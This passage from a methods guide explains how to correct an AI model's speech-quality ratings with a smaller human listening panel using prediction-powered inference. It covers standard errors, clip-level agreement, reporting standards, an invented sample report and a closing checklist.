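The model's average over the 1,000 clips is 3.9. On the 100 clips with both kinds of rating, the listeners' averages are 0.4 points lower than the model's scores, on average. The corrected estimate is

3.9 + (−0.4) = 3.5.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model. The intervals stay valid even if the model is biased, because researchers use the human sample to estimate the bias and correct for it. The method also works for medians and regression coefficients, so it could help when machine-made word norms give effects of the wrong size in a regression.

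The corrected estimate has two sources of random error: the choice of the 1,000 clips and the choice of the 100 that listeners rated. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the human-minus-model differences one of 0.5, the standard error is

√(0.6²/1000 + 0.5²/100) ≈ 0.053.

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.054 after allowing for the 100 clips being part of the 1,000. The listeners' ratings alone would give 0.8/√100 = 0.08. Without the model, the 20 listeners would have had to rate about 220 clips to match the corrected estimate's precision. If the laboratory cares only about these 1,000 clips and not about other sentences, the corrected estimate's standard error falls to about 0.047, against 0.076 for the listeners alone.

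The gain arises because the differences vary less than the listeners' averages (0.5 against 0.8). How much less depends on the correlation between the model and the panel, and these figures imply a correlation of 0.78. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when the model rates far more items than people do, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation. That rule gives 61% here, but the actual saving is about 55% because the model rates only nine additional clips for each one that listeners rate.

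With a weak model, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the model. At a correlation of 0.2, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.9, more than the listeners' averages themselves. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the model's scores by a weight, λ, which the researcher calculates from the data. In Gao and colleagues' version, with n clips rated by both and U rated only by the model,

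λ = covariance of human and model scores / ((1 + n/U) × variance of model scores).

In the example, the weight λ is 0.375 / (1.11 × 0.36), or 0.94, so weighting makes almost no difference. If the model's scores are uncorrelated with the listeners', λ is 0 and the estimate is the listeners' average. The table shows the standard error in the same study for other correlations. With listeners alone, it is always 0.080.

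| Correlation between model and panel | Plain correction | Weighted correction | Clips that listeners alone would have to rate to match the weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.080 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 117 |
| 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.066 | 148 |
| 0.78 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 221 |
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 369 |

If the correlation is below about 0.4, the model saves so little that it is hardly worth using. The correction also does not help if the model gives every clip the same score, and it barely helps if listeners have already rated most of the clips.

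A comparison of two synthesisers needs its own calculation. If both read the same sentences, the researcher applies the correction to the difference between their scores on each sentence, and the saving in human ratings depends on how well the model predicts those differences. In the 2026 VoiceMOS Challenge, the best rank correlation was 0.779 for predicting the quality of single clips but 0.487 for predicting which of two cleaned-up versions was better. Squaring these correlations suggests savings of about 61% and 24%. Gao and colleagues propose averaging the squared correlation over all pairs of systems and choosing the automatic rater with the highest average.

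According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), the guarantee requires that both sets of items be random draws from the same source and that the model be independent of the human sample. Training the model on the 100 clips, or picking the prompt that fits them best, would break that independence. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to use the same human ratings for both training and correction. It trains the model several times, each time leaving out part of the human sample, and measures the errors on that part.

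The model also doesn't reduce the error from the choice of listeners. If some of the 20 are generous and others strict, and their personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, another panel of 20 could easily rate every clip 0.09 higher or lower (0.4/√20). Including this error raises the standard error from 0.053 to about 0.10 with the model and from 0.08 to about 0.12 without it, so the model's advantage is much smaller. Using 100 listeners who each rate 20 clips takes the same 2,000 ratings and cuts the error from the choice of listeners to 0.04.

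The laboratory could also spread those 2,000 ratings over more clips. With five ratings on each of 400 clips, the listeners' ratings alone would give a standard error of about 0.044 from the choice of clips, which is smaller than the error from using the model with 100 clips. Adding the model would reduce it to about 0.036. Twenty ratings per clip are worth the money mainly if the laboratory also wants to know how well the model does on single clips.

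### Agreement clip by clip

The corrected average can be accurate even when the model is wrong about individual clips, so the write-up should report agreement on single clips separately. For the 100 shared clips, it should give the correlation (0.78), the ceiling (0.97), the offset (−0.4) and the size of the errors. If the differences follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between −1.4 and +0.6, so the model's score for one clip may be more than a point too high.

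A study should report both the errors and the correlation, because the error can be low even when agreement is weak. On a scale from 0 to 5, Li and colleagues' models had a smaller average error on chatbot answers than on sentence similarity (8.5% of the scale against 10.2%), but a much lower intraclass correlation with people's ratings (0.52 against 0.91).

If listeners also rated clarity or expressiveness, each scale needs its own figures. Li and colleagues' overall agreement was 0.85, but agreement on individual tasks ranged from 0.52 to 0.91. A reader who saw only the overall figure would expect good agreement on every task.

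The clips on which the model and the listeners differ most are worth listening to. Suppose 20 of the 100 clips are questions, which the voice reads with the wrong intonation. The listeners rate these 1.2 points below the model and the other 80 only 0.2 points below, which gives the same average difference of −0.4. The corrected average of 3.5 is still right. But if the laboratory subtracted 0.4 from every clip's rating, the ratings would be 0.8 points too high for the questions and 0.2 points too low for the other clips. A table of the ten largest differences, with the text of each clip, would make this pattern easy to see.

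The laboratory should also publish the raw data. The model's data should have one row per call, with the clip, the wording, the date, the full reply and the extracted score. The panel's data should include each listener's ratings under an anonymous code. Other people can then try another read-out, calculate another measure of agreement or look for groups of listeners who disagree. Later models may be trained on the published ratings, so anyone who repeats the study will need fresh ones for at least some clips.

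### Published guidance and actual practice

Guidance on listening tests is mostly settled. ITU's standard for laboratory tests, P.800, dates from 1996 and is still in force. ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), known as P.808, covers the test material, design and procedure for online tests, which people take at home on their own devices. ITU describes online tests as a complement to laboratory tests, not a substitute. ITU's *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016) sets out the minimum information that should accompany a mean opinion score.

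Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, examined 80 papers from a 2022 speech conference and found that many gave too little detail about how listeners were recruited, screened, instructed and paid, or about where they lived and which languages they spoke. To test whether such details matter, Chiang and colleagues ran listening tests on three well-known speech synthesisers under different conditions. They got at least three of the six possible rankings. A reader who doesn't know a test's conditions therefore can't tell whether its ranking would hold under others.

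Guidance on language models is much newer. Feuerriegel and colleagues published their checklist, *GUIDE-LLM*, in July 2026. They began with 29 possible items and asked experts to vote on them in two rounds, with 68 experts in the first and 80 in the second. Each of the 14 final items won more than two thirds of the votes. Many of the experts also co-wrote the paper, which Feuerriegel and colleagues list as a limitation. Some researchers already use the checklist. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, includes the form.

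The table compares GUIDE-LLM with the list that Cooper and colleagues wrote for reviewers of speech synthesis papers. The laboratory needs both, and together they still leave gaps.

| Information | Cooper and colleagues | *GUIDE-LLM* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clips and of ratings per clip | Yes | No |
| Question and scale for the listeners | Yes | Yes |
| Exact version of the model and date of use | Name of the predictor only | Yes |
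| Prompt, settings and number of runs | No | Yes |
| Treatment of unusable replies | No | Yes |
| Comparison with other models | No | Optional |
| Whether the model may have seen the ratings in training | No | Optional |
| Offset and absolute error | No | No |
| Effect of removing the audio or changing the wording | No | No |

The optional items are ones that too few experts voted to include. They should be compulsory for studies of machine ratings, because the choice of model can reverse a conclusion and a model may have memorised published ratings. GUIDE-LLM was developed mainly for models that read text, so it has no item for the form in which the model received a recording. A completed checklist doesn't prove that a study is good, and Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that people can reduce any checklist to ticking boxes.

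### A sample report

The laboratory's write-up might look like this. All the details are invented.

> We estimated how natural native speakers would rate a synthetic English voice on average, using machine ratings of 1,000 clips and human ratings of 100 of them, drawn at random before we collected any ratings. Twenty native English speakers, recruited online and paid £12 an hour, rated all 100 clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) in random order (reliability 0.94, ceiling on correlation 0.97). Audio model A (version 2026-09-15, through the API, 2–4 November 2026) received each clip in a separate call, with the listeners' instructions and no transcript. We scored each clip as the expected value over the five digits. We had chosen the prompt wording using 50 other clips. The model's average was 3.9. On the shared clips, the listeners' ratings were 0.4 points lower on average, and the two sets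 of ratings correlated at 0.78 (mean absolute error 0.5; 95% of differences between −1.4 and 0.6). The corrected average is 3.5, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 3.6 for the choice of clips, or 3.3 to 3.7 if we also allow for the choice of listeners. Two other wordings gave correlations of 0.71 and 0.75 and corrected averages within 0.05 of this one. Without the audio, the correlation was 0.04. An open-weight model correlated at 0.55 and also gave a corrected average of 3.5. Audio model A overrated questions by 1.2 points and other sentences by 0.2, so its scores for single clips should not be used to choose between sentence types. The prompts, all replies and the individual human ratings are public.

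### Checklist

- State what the study estimates, for which listeners, and whether the machine ratings will screen, add to or replace human ones.
- Describe how the items were drawn, and how many there were to choose from.
- Give the number of listeners and of ratings per item, who the listeners were, their exact question, and the reliability and ceiling.
- Describe everything the model received, including labels and transcripts.
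- Give the exact model version, the dates and the means of access.
- Print the full prompt and explain how it was chosen.
- Give the scale, the method of reading the score, the number of repeats and the treatment of unusable replies.
- Report the results for several wordings, for a run without the audio and, if the main model is closed, for an open-weight model.
- Report the item-level correlation, offset and absolute error for each scale.
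- Correct any average with the human sample, and say which sources of error the interval covers.
- List the items on which the model and the listeners differ most.
- Publish the raw replies and the individual human ratings.
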